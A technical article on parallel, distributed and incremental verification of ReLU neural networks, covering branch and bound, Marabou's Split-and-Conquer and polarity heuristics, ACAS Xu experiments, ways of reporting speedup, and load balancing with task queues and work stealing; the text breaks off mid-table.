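# Parallel, distributed and incremental solving of neural network verification queries

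## Verification queries, search trees and speedup

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves or refutes statements about a trained network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. Engineers want such proofs for a network that helps to steer an aircraft, because the range contains infinitely many inputs and testing can check only some of them. Exact methods can be slow because they search through cases whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and some proofs have taken days. Parallel and distributed solving spreads this search over many processors or machines, while incremental solving reuses findings from one proof in the next.

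### What a query is

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden output condition. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) writes the query for a network f as a pair (X, Y), where X is the input region and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if some x in X gives f(x) in Y, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. These labels come from logic solvers, and SAT is usually the unwanted answer. To prove a property, one makes its violation the forbidden condition, and the property holds if the answer is UNSAT.

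A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)
y = −a − b

Both hidden neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore has two phases, active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. The property to prove is y > −5, so the forbidden condition is y ≤ −5. The two neurons are never both positive, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which cannot fall below −4, and the answer is UNSAT. A solver has to reach the same answer with a method that also works on networks too complicated to simplify by hand.

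A complete verifier always returns the correct SAT or UNSAT answer, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are usually faster, but they fail to prove some true properties. The definition of a complete verifier assumes exact arithmetic, and in practice solvers fall slightly short of it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used floating-point numbers for speed in *Reluplex*, an early complete solver for ReLU networks, and acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

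### Branch and bound, step by step

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, a search that alternates between bounding and splitting. Bounding computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs. If these limits are not enough to decide a query, splitting divides it into subproblems that together cover it.

On the toy network, the bounding method that needs the least computation passes the input ranges through one layer at a time. Both sums lie between −4 and 4, so a and b lie between 0 and 4, and y lies between −8 and 0. The lower limit of −8 is correct but too loose to rule out y ≤ −5, because the calculation allows a and b to equal 4 at the same time, which no input can produce. Both neurons are still unstable, meaning the bounds computed so far do not settle their phases.

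So the solver splits, for example on the phase of the first neuron. In the inactive case, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and a = 0. Since b is at most 4, y is at least −4, and the subproblem is UNSAT. In the active case, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which makes the input of the second neuron zero or negative, so b = 0 and y is again at least −4. This last step works only if the bounding method uses the new constraint together with the original input ranges. The solver has then proved the property with three bounding computations.

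Splitting on input ranges takes longer here, with seven bounding computations in total. Cutting x₁ at zero gives two halves, and the layer-by-layer bound in each is y ≥ −6, which is still not enough. Cutting both halves at x₂ = 0 gives four quarters, each with y ≥ −4. The difference grows on networks with many inputs, where *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats input splitting as inefficient and splits on phases instead.

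Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −4 and 4, the ReLU curve never rises above the line joining its two endpoints, so a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and b ≤ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2. Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4, and the original query is settled without splitting. Bounds that use such linear relations take more computation than plain ranges, and much of solver design is choosing how much computation to use on each subproblem before splitting it.

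The splits form a search tree, with the original query at the root and the closed subproblems at the leaves. In the general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues, the solver keeps a list of open subproblems, removes one, splits it and bounds the pieces. It discards every piece whose bounds exclude a violation and adds the rest to the list.

The proof is valid because no split loses an input. Every value of x₁ + x₂ is either at most zero or at least zero, and every x₁ lies in one half of its range or the other. Each query in the tree is therefore the union of its children, so the root is the union of the leaves. Children can safely overlap at a boundary, but a violation in a gap between them could be missed. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) call a division without gaps exhaustive, and their correctness theorem requires it.

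SAT answers can therefore take less work than UNSAT answers. If the forbidden condition were y ≤ −3 instead, the input (2, 2) would violate the property, because its output is −4. Once the solver found this input in one leaf, it could answer SAT and abandon the other leaves. To answer UNSAT, it must rule out a violation in every leaf. A SAT answer is also easier to check, since anyone can run the network on the claimed violating input, while checking an UNSAT answer involves the entire tree.

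### How large the tree can grow

With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of phases, so the search tree has 2^k leaves in the worst case. At each leaf, all the phases are fixed and the network is a linear function, so linear programming can decide the remaining question in polynomial time.

A method that always avoids this growth is unlikely, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Katz and colleagues published the claim in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The original proof of membership in NP relied on guessing a violating input, without showing that one of manageable size exists. Sälzer and Lange guess the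 phases instead and solve the rest with linear programming. To prove hardness, they translate 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many three-part "or" clauses at once, into a network. A single ReLU can represent a clause because, when each input is 0 or 1, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise.

Sälzer and Lange show that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. This is the theoretical reason solvers settle as many ReLU phases as they can by bounding before they split.

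### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The ACAS Xu networks recur throughout this literature. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with neural networks. The resulting 45 networks together take less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, for example that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

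Three hundred ReLUs allow about 2 × 10^90 phase combinations. Actual trees were far smaller, because after splits on about 10% of the neurons, bounding often fixed the phases of all the others. Tree size also varied widely between properties. For the first property, Reluplex proved 41 networks safe with 1,522,384 splits in 394,517 seconds (about four and a half days) and timed out on the other four. For the fourth, it proved 42 networks safe with 23,940 splits in about three and a half hours. The average was roughly 37,000 splits per network for the first property and 570 for the fourth, on identical architectures, so network size is a poor predictor of how long a particular query will take. The number of subproblems is a better but still rough guide, since the average time per split was about a quarter of a second for the first property and half a second for the fourth.

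Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have since solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

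### Where time can be saved

A solver can use the search tree to reduce solving time in three ways. The first is to solve branches in parallel on separate workers (threads, processes, machines or cloud functions), because neither subproblem created by a split depends on the other's result. The solver Marabou divides queries this way.

The search tree depends on the method as well as the query. The toy problem needed one, three or seven bounding computations depending on the method, and real solvers differ in the same way. On the first ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition, the solver nnenum took 0.99 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37 seconds. Five queries later, nnenum took 3.62 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 1.74 seconds. A portfolio is a set of solvers or solver settings that exploits such differences by running its members in parallel or by choosing one for each query.

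The search tree can also be reused after a query is solved. If the next query concerns a slightly altered network, or a smaller input region of the same network, the old splits may still be useful and some of the old findings may still hold. Incremental verification saves both and starts the next search from them.

### Measuring the gain

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a job to its answer. CPU time is the total time that all processors spend computing. Dividing a search tree among workers shortens wall-clock time but generally leaves CPU time the same or increases it, while reusing earlier work can reduce both. Speedup is a stated baseline's time divided by the new method's time on the same queries, and efficiency is speedup divided by the number of workers.

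An example from Wu and colleagues shows how two splits with the same CPU time can differ in wall-clock time. Suppose that splitting on one neuron yields subproblems of 10 and 300 seconds, and splitting on another yields 150 and 160. The CPU time is 310 seconds either way. Two workers finish the uneven pair in 300 seconds, a speedup of 1.03 and an efficiency of 0.52 over one worker on the same pair. They finish the even pair in 160 seconds, a speedup of 1.94 and an efficiency of 0.97. A different baseline, such as one worker on the undivided query, could give quite different figures for the same run. Efficiency can exceed 1 on SAT queries. If the 10-second subproblem contains a violation and a lone worker starts with the 300-second one, it needs 310 seconds, while two workers need 10.

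Over a set of queries there are several ways to condense the speedups into one number. Take four invented queries:

| Query | Baseline (s) | New method (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| D | 500 | 250 | 2 |

The ratio of total times is 562/265, or 2.1. It measures how much faster the whole batch finishes, and query D dominates it. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four speedups, is 3.0. It describes a typical query and gives every query the same weight however long it ran, so a doubling on one cancels a halving on another. The best case, 40, is the speedup on a single query. The spread in published work can be just as wide. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports speedups of up to 43 for its tool and a geometric mean of 2.4 on image classifiers.

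Timeouts distort all these figures. Suppose the time limit is 600 seconds and we add a query E, which the new method solves in 60 seconds and the baseline would solve in 6,000. The experimenter learns only that the baseline needs more than 600 seconds. If we add a query F instead, the baseline solves it in 30 seconds and the new method times out.

| Queries counted | Ratio of totals | Geometric mean | Best case |
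|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 2.1 | 3.0 | 40 |
| A to D and E, baseline entered as 600 s | 3.6 | 3.8 | 40 |
| A to D and E, baseline at its true 6,000 s | 20 | 6.0 | 100 |
| A to D and F, new method entered as 600 s | 0.7 | 1.3 | 40 |

Recording the time limit as the running time of an unsolved query understates the gain on E by any measure. It also understates the loss on F, and the best-case speedup does not reflect the failure at all. Leaving out unsolved queries gives the same results as the top row in either case, as if E and F had never been tested. The time limit often has little to do with how difficult the queries are. For example, the competition's limit of 116 seconds for ACAS Xu is what fits 186 queries into six hours. A reported speedup should therefore include the time limit and the number of queries each method solved.

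## Dividing a query in Marabou: input ranges and neuron phases

Marabou is an open-source complete verifier developed from Reluplex. Its parallel method, Split-and-Conquer, divides a query into subproblems and gives them to ordinary copies of the solver. When Wu and colleagues described the method in full in 2020, they knew of only two other verifiers that ran in parallel, Neurify and its predecessor ReluVal.

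Choosing good splits is difficult because nobody knows in advance how long a subproblem will take. Wu and colleagues found that many splits do not help, since one subproblem, and sometimes both, took about as long as the original query or longer. Split-and-Conquer therefore gives every subproblem a time limit and splits it again if it is not solved in time.

### The algorithm line by line

In the terms used so far, the algorithm is:

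```
1  divide the query into N₀ parts; queue each with budget T₀
2  while the queue is not empty:
3      take a subproblem and its budget t from the queue
4      run the solver on the subproblem for at most t seconds
5      if the answer is SAT, return SAT
6      if time ran out, divide the subproblem into N parts;
       queue each with budget F × t
7  return UNSAT
```

Line 1 splits the query into N₀ subproblems. Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors so that every worker has a subproblem from the start. If the solver returns SAT on line 4, the whole query is SAT. If it returns UNSAT, that subproblem is closed and the loop continues. If it runs out of time, line 6 replaces the subproblem with N smaller ones and multiplies the time budget by F.

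In the main experiments N was 4 and F was 1.5. The initial budget T₀, in seconds, was a tenth of the network's size. If size means the number of ReLUs, this is 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network. A subproblem that times out after 30 seconds becomes four subproblems with 45 seconds each, and each of those that times out becomes four more with 67.5 seconds each. After five such rounds the budget is about 228 seconds, and one initial subproblem may have become 1,024. Wu and colleagues chose these values with a grid search on a small subset of their benchmarks.

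A small T₀ or F, or a large N, makes the algorithm divide sooner and more often. An infinite T₀ turns off re-partitioning, so each worker keeps its initial part until it has solved it. Setting F above 1 also helps the algorithm terminate, because the budget eventually exceeds the time that a subproblem needs. If F were 1 and the budget were too short for even the easier parts, the algorithm could keep dividing without solving anything.

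The loop is easy to run in parallel because no solver call depends on another. A free worker can take a subproblem from the queue and, if the solver call times out, divide it and add the new subproblems to the queue. With several workers, an empty queue proves UNSAT only when no worker is still busy, since a busy worker may have to divide its subproblem.

Split-and-Conquer was modelled on cube-and-conquer, a method for very hard Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A cube assigns values to a few of the variables, for example "p is true and q is false". Cube-and-conquer adds a different cube to each copy of the formula and solves the copies in parallel. It chooses the variables by lookahead, which tries candidate values and checks how much each one simplifies the formula. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used cube-and-conquer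 in 2016 to solve the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring the whole numbers. For a neural network, the counterpart of a cube is a set of phases for a few ReLU neurons, such as "neuron 3 is active and neuron 8 is inactive".

### Why the answer is correct

Wu and colleagues state without proof that Split-and-Conquer is sound and complete if every division is exhaustive and the underlying solver is itself sound and complete.

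An input that violates the property in one part also violates it in the original query, so a SAT answer is correct. If a violating input exists, at least one of the initial parts contains it. The solver cannot prove that part UNSAT, and if it runs out of time, at least one of the new parts contains the same input. Some unsolved subproblem therefore always contains the input, so the algorithm can reach line 7 only if no violating input exists.

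This argument does not depend on the order of the queue, the time budgets or the choice of splits. A bad choice can make the search very slow but cannot make the answer wrong, so developers can safely experiment with heuristics.

### How many calls run out of time

A solver call that times out is mostly wasted, because the algorithm starts again on the parts of the query. On UNSAT queries, however, fewer than 1/N of all calls can time out.

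To see why, let t be the number of calls that run out of time. Every call works either on one of the N₀ initial parts or on one of the N parts that a timed-out call left behind. On an UNSAT query the algorithm has to work through all of them, so the total number of calls is N₀ + Nt. The fraction that run out of time is

t / (N₀ + Nt),

which is less than t / (Nt) = 1/N because N₀ is at least 1. If the solver first tries the whole query (N₀ = 1) and divides by four, five timeouts mean 21 calls in all, and 5/21 is 24%. With eight initial parts, five timeouts mean 28 calls, or 18%.

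Wu and colleagues reach the same bound by counting the nodes of a tree. They count the original query as a timed-out call, although their algorithm as written divides the query before calling the solver. The bound holds either way, but it does not hold for SAT queries, where the search can stop early. For example, if the first call times out and the second finds a violation, half of the calls have timed out.

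The bound also applies to the number of calls, not their running time. Suppose the initial budget is 5 seconds and F is 1.5. In the example with 21 calls, the whole query times out after 5 seconds and its four parts after 7.5 seconds each, wasting 35 seconds of CPU time in total. If the remaining 16 calls take 1 second each, the timed-out calls account for 69% of the total time. If they take 11 seconds each, just under their limit of 11.25, the share is 17%. The wasted share is therefore largest when a division suddenly makes the subproblems easy, in which case a shorter initial budget would have been better.

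### Input ranges or neuron phases

Marabou can divide a subproblem by cutting the range of an input or by fixing the phase of a neuron. An earlier version already had input splitting, and Wu and colleagues added phase splitting in 2020. They illustrate input splitting with two inputs, −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. Adding two hidden neurons makes it possible to compare the strategies on the same formula:

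u = max(0, x₁)
v = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The value entering u lies between −2 and 1, and the value entering v between −4 and 3, so both neurons are unstable.

Input splitting on x₁ cuts x₁'s range at its midpoint, −0.5. In the lower half, x₁ is always negative, so u is inactive. In the upper half, x₁ lies between −0.5 and 1, so u remains unstable. The sum entering v lies between −4 and 1.5 in the lower half and between −2.5 and 3 in the upper half, so v is unstable in both. Cutting x₂ at zero instead would fix neither neuron's phase.

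Phase splitting on v produces one subproblem with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and v = 0, and another with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and v = x₁ + x₂. This fixes the phase of v in both subproblems, but u remains unstable because x₁ can still be positive or negative. In the plane of the two inputs, the phase split cuts diagonally along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where v changes phase, while input splitting can only cut horizontally or vertically.

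A phase split always settles at least one neuron, whereas an input split may settle none. But an input split narrows the range of every first-layer neuron that depends on that input, so it can settle many neurons at once. The width of the range that enters a first-layer neuron is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If all n inputs contribute equally, halving the range of one reduces this width by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but only 0.06% for a 784-pixel image.

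Cutting every input does not solve this problem, because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each range once gives 32 subproblems for a network with five inputs and about 10^236 for one with 784. Many newer verifiers split on ReLUs for this reason, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025).

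Input splitting has practical advantages when a network has few inputs. Each part is an ordinary query on the same network with a smaller input region, so any verifier can solve it. Each part is also a refinement of the query it came from, so Elsaleh and colleagues can reuse that query's conflicts when solving the part. The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this rule ignores how the network depends on each input, and an alternative is to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bounds. An earlier Marabou heuristic chose the input by repeatedly running the network on sample points. Wu and colleagues found that this heuristic took considerable time, and that both it and the widest-range rule worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs.

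### Polarity

Phase splitting requires a way to choose among hundreds of neurons. Wu and colleagues wanted to pick splits that tighten many other bounds, and as a quick substitute for measuring this directly they introduced polarity. If the value entering an unstable neuron lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b, the polarity is

p = (a + b) / (b − a).

A neuron's polarity lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the neuron's range is symmetric around zero. Neuron u has the range [−2, 1], so its polarity is (−2 + 1) / (1 + 2) = −1/3. Neuron v has the range [−4, 3], so its polarity is −1/7.

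Polarity measures how a split divides the neuron's range. The active phase keeps a fraction b / (b − a) of the range, which equals (1 + p)/2, and the inactive phase keeps the rest. Splitting on u puts one third of the range in the active subproblem and two thirds in the inactive one. A neuron with the range [−1, 9] has a polarity of 0.8, so its active subproblem keeps 90% of the range. That subproblem is probably almost as hard as the original, while the inactive one is probably easy. When the polarity is near zero, the two subproblems will probably be about equally hard.

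Two workers finish only when the slower subproblem is solved, so the split into 150 and 160 seconds in the earlier example was better than the split into 10 and 300. Re-partitioning reduces the delay from an uneven split, because the 300-second subproblem would exceed its time budget and be divided, and the idle worker could take some of the parts. The time already spent on that subproblem would still be lost.

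Polarity doesn't account for the rest of the network, so a neuron can have a perfectly symmetric range and hardly any influence on the output. Wu and colleagues partly correct for this by considering only the first 5% of unsettled neurons, counted from the input side, and choosing the one with polarity closest to zero. Settling an early neuron can tighten the bounds of later neurons that depend on it. On an ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unsettled, the choice is among the first 15, which are all in the first hidden layer.

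Marabou also uses the sign of the polarity to decide which phase to explore first. It starts with the active phase if the polarity is positive and the inactive phase if it is negative. The wider part of the range seems more likely to contain a violation, and on a SAT query, finding a violation early ends the search.

Marabou applies the same rule when it repairs an assignment. Like Reluplex, the 2020 version first found values that satisfied all the linear constraints and then checked the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's input has the range [−2, 1], and the current assignment sets the input to −1 and the output to 1. This violates the ReLU. The solver can either change the output to 0, which makes the neuron inactive, or change the input to 1, which makes it active. Since the polarity is −1/3, it changes the output to 0.

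### Iterative propagation

Some networks have many neurons with very uneven splits, which Wu and colleagues exploit in a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. For each unstable neuron, Marabou temporarily assumes the phase that looks easier and runs the solver for a short time, 2 seconds in the main experiments. If the solver proves this case UNSAT, no violating input can have the neuron in that phase, so Marabou permanently fixes the neuron in the other phase. If the solver runs out of time, the neuron stays unstable. If a pass fixes at least one neuron, Marabou starts another pass, because the new constraint may make further proofs possible.

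The step is easy to run in parallel because each test is a separate solver call. It mostly removes neurons with one very easy phase, so the remaining neurons are more likely to give balanced splits.

One pass over 300 neurons can take 600 seconds of CPU time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. This adds a lot of time to queries that the solver would otherwise answer in a few seconds. Wu and colleagues also varied the time limit per neuron on 120 queries with 32 cores. The preprocessing fixed between 14.1% and 18.7% of the ReLUs on average, with longer limits fixing more, but raising the limit beyond 8 seconds did not reduce the total time further.

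### The experiment on 680 queries

Wu and colleagues tested these techniques on 680 queries from three sources:

- 180 queries applied four safety properties to each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.
- 200 queries concerned TinyTaxiNet, a pair of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels. They asked whether slight changes to the image could shift the estimate by more than a set distance.
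- 300 queries asked whether slight changes to a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, from the MNIST dataset, could make a network classify it as a particular wrong digit. The three MNIST networks had 100, 200 and 400 ReLUs.

Each parallel run used eight cores, and the baseline was the ordinary sequential version of Marabou on one core. All runs had a limit of one hour of wall-clock time per query. The table gives the number of queries solved.

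| Queries | Sequential, 1 core | Input splitting, 8 cores | Phase splitting, 8 cores | Best configuration, 8 cores | Neurify, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, SAT | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu, UNSAT | 101 | 130 | 125 | 131 | 133 |
| TinyTaxiNet, SAT | 34 | 34 | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| TinyTaxiNet, UNSAT | 141 | 110 | 147 | 149 | 146 |
| MNIST, SAT | 11 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 27 |
| MNIST, UNSAT | 140 | 78 | 181 | 185 | 153 |
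| All 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 | 533 |

The best configuration split input ranges on ACAS Xu and neuron phases on the image networks. It also used iterative propagation and the polarity rule for the order of phases.

On the MNIST queries with UNSAT answers, input splitting solved 78 with eight cores, while the sequential solver solved 140 with one. Phase splitting solved 181. Input splitting's poor result would be expected from the calculation for 784 inputs, because each cut leaves subproblems nearly as hard as the original and the time spent before the cut is lost. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, input splitting solved slightly more queries than phase splitting.

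The comparison between the two splitting strategies is fair because they had the same hardware and time limit. The comparison with the sequential solver is less fair because eight cores provide eight times as much computation in an hour. The experiment did not include a sequential run with an eight-hour limit, which would have shown how much of the gain from 467 to 554 came from splitting rather than from the extra computation.

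The polarity rule and iterative propagation made a smaller difference. With the better splitting strategy for each benchmark but neither addition, Marabou solved 559 queries. The polarity rule alone raised this to 566, iterative propagation alone to 562, and the two together to 574. Iterative propagation alone helped only with UNSAT queries, and the number of SAT answers fell from 101 to 99. The polarity rule increased both counts, although in theory the order of phases should matter little for UNSAT queries, where the solver has to rule out both phases. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rule also affects which neurons the solver splits on, because it changes how the solver repairs assignments.

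### Why the run times give no speedup

Wu and colleagues also report total run times, but each total covers only the queries that configuration solved, so the ratio of two totals doesn't measure relative speed. On the MNIST queries with SAT answers, for example, the sequential solver took 2,349 seconds to solve 11 queries, and the best configuration took 19,351 seconds to solve 29. Each additional hard query can add as much as an hour to the total.

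Comparing total times is fair for the third and fourth ACAS Xu properties, because every configuration solved all 45 queries for each. The speedups below are ratios of these total times, with the sequential solver on the undivided query as the baseline.

| Property | Sequential (s) | Input splitting (s) | Speedup | Phase splitting (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 18,263 | 4,910 | 3.7 | 4,581 | 4.0 |
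| Fourth | 6,694 | 1,479 | 4.5 | 2,217 | 3.0 |

With eight workers, the efficiency is between 0.38 and 0.57. These queries are relatively easy, since the sequential solver finished all of them within the hour, and the benefit may be greater on harder ones. On the first property, the sequential solver proved 17 networks safe and input splitting proved 42, but the speedup can't be calculated because some queries went unsolved.

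On the same two properties, adding iterative propagation to input splitting increased the total time for the 90 queries from 6,389 to 10,166 seconds. For the six of these queries with SAT answers, the combined time rose from 21 to 191 seconds.

Neurify proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou's best configuration took 53,717 seconds to prove 131. Over all the benchmarks, however, Neurify solved 41 fewer queries than Marabou, and it rarely solved a query that had already taken 1,500 seconds. Wu and colleagues think this may be because Neurify divides the input region early and often. This quickly settles queries that need only a few divisions, but on others the number of subproblems grows exponentially. Marabou spends longer on each subproblem before dividing it, which makes it slower on easy queries but more successful on hard ones.

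These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Marabou's best configuration left four of the 180 ACAS Xu queries unsolved after an hour on eight cores, far behind the 2026 competition results described earlier. The comparison of input and phase splitting is more relevant today, and Marabou's default settings still reflect it.

### Marabou since 2020

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a largely rebuilt solver that keeps the Split-and-Conquer mode. By default, this mode now splits on input ranges only if the network has at most ten inputs. For networks with more inputs, it splits on neurons, or more generally on any piecewise-linear function. Alternatively, the solver can run in a portfolio mode, where each worker attempts the whole query with a different random seed.

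The default parameters have changed slightly. Marabou's Python documentation lists four workers, an initial budget of 5 seconds, a division into four parts after each timeout and a budget factor of 1.5. With zero initial divisions, Marabou first tries to solve the whole query and divides it only if 5 seconds are not enough. This avoids the overhead of splitting easy queries, but on a hard query the other workers are idle for the first 5 seconds.

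The solver that runs on each subproblem has changed much more. It now minimises a measure of how far the current assignment violates the ReLUs and similar constraints, instead of using the Reluplex procedure. It also computes tighter bounds at every step of the search. Wu, Isac and colleagues compared it with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries, using one core for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. A tenfold speedup on one core is larger than any that eight cores gave on the ACAS Xu properties in 2020, and it does not rule out using more cores.

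After an UNSAT answer, Marabou can produce a proof that a separate program checks. In the 2024 version, this feature did not yet work in parallel mode, so users who wanted such a proof had to solve the query sequentially.

### Newer ways to choose a split

The rule of ten inputs fixes the type of split for the whole query. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) instead scores every input and every unstable neuron on the same scale, and splits on the one with the highest score at each step. The score takes into account how a split would affect the looseness of the bounds. On two benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, this worked better than a score based only on the network's local gradient.

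Other recent work concerns the choice of neuron. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, trained a program to make this choice by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards and penalties. The penalty for a split was the number of further splits it led to, as a fraction of the largest number possible. The program first imitated existing heuristics and then practised on its own. Swisa and Katz compared it with three of Marabou's heuristics on ACAS Xu, using one processor and a limit of one hour:

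| Heuristic | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time (s) | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bounds, and pseudo-impact tracks how much the solver's cost function was reduced by earlier splits on a neuron. Each timeout counts as one hour in the average times.

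The learned heuristic was the best, but only slightly better than polarity, whose formula needs just two numbers per neuron. Training took about two hours for each of the two sets of queries. Compared with polarity, the learned heuristic saved 79 seconds per safety query, or 3.7 hours over all 170, which is more than the training time. For a user with only a few queries, training would take longer than the time it saved. All four runs used pseudo-impact for the first three splits, which create the largest subproblems, so the experiment does not show how well any of these heuristics would divide a query among workers.

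*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the top of the search tree. It returns to lookahead, the idea behind cube-and-conquer. Wu and colleagues had replaced lookahead with the polarity score, which is much faster to compute. In Marabou, the new method selects ten candidate neurons with a polarity-style score and simulates two levels of splitting on each. It does this only for the first five levels of the tree, then switches to an ordinary heuristic.

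To compare the candidates, the method counts how many other neurons each split settles. If a split settles a neurons in one subproblem and b in the other, its score is ab / (a + b + 1). A split that settles nine neurons in one subproblem and one in the other scores 0.8, and a split that settles five in each scores 2.3. Like polarity, the formula favors balanced splits, but it uses a split's observed effects on the whole network instead of the range of a single neuron.

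The simulation can also fix a neuron's phase permanently. If a neuron is active in both subproblems of a simulated split, it must be active in the original problem, because the two subproblems together cover every case of the original. Iterative propagation would need an UNSAT proof to reach the same conclusion.

The effect of lookahead varied between benchmarks. On 235 queries about patterns of neuron activity, it increased the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47, but the number fell to 36 when Davis and colleagues changed the depth setting from five to four or six. On 120 queries about networks in computer systems, lookahead increased the number solved with pseudo-impact from 82 to 94. On the MNIST networks the differences were small, and in two cases Marabou solved slightly fewer queries with lookahead. α,β-CROWN, which already simulated one level of splitting, solved two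 more queries with lookahead, and its average time on the harder UNSAT queries fell by 15% to 24%.

Lookahead is worthwhile only if the query is hard enough. On one easy query it increased Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, and on a hard one it reduced the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 for the simulation. Split-and-Conquer would be a natural place to use lookahead because, with the current defaults, Marabou divides a query only after failing to solve it in 5 seconds.

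## Load balancing: task queues, work stealing and a run on 1,000 cloud workers

The simplest way to use several workers is to give each one a part of the query at the start and wait for all of them to finish. The parts rarely take equally long to solve, even if each covers, for example, a quarter of the input region. Bounding may settle one quarter immediately, while in another the outputs come close to the forbidden set and the solver has to split hundreds of times. The job then lasts as long as its slowest part, and the other workers are idle for most of it. Load balancing reduces this idle time by moving subproblems between workers during the search.

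### One uneven tree on four workers

Suppose a solver divides a query into four parts, A, B, C and D, and needs one second to bound any subproblem. A and B close without a split. C needs one split, after which its children C1 and C2 close. D needs three levels of splits, first into D1 and D2, then into D11, D12, D21 and D22, and finally into eight leaves from D111 to D222. D accounts for 15 of the 20 subproblems. One worker would need 20 seconds, so four workers need at least 5.

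Under fixed assignment, each worker keeps the part it received. Workers 1 and 2 finish after one second and worker 3 after three, but worker 4 needs 15 seconds for D. The speedup is 1.3 and the efficiency 0.33. A fifth worker would not help, because the slowest part would still take 15 seconds.

With a shared queue, workers add every new subproblem to a common list and take the oldest one from it. In the first second they bound A, B, C and D, and in the next they bound C1, C2, D1 and D2. D1 and D2 split into four subproblems, which the workers bound in the third second. Those four split into eight leaves, which take the fourth and fifth seconds. Every worker is busy throughout, and the search finishes in 5 seconds with an efficiency of 1.

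In work stealing, each worker keeps its own list of subproblems instead of sharing one. A worker that splits a subproblem continues with one child and puts the other on its list. A worker with nothing left takes a subproblem from another worker's list. The table is based on the assumptions that a steal takes one second and that the worker always picks a non-empty list.

| Second | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
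|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | steals C2 | steals D2 | C1 | D1 |
| 3 | C2 | D2 | steals D12 | D11 |
| 4 | steals D22 | D21 | D12 | D111 |
| 5 | D22 | D211 | D121 | D112 |
| 6 | D221 | D212 | D122 | steals D222 |
| 7 | idle | idle | idle | D222 |

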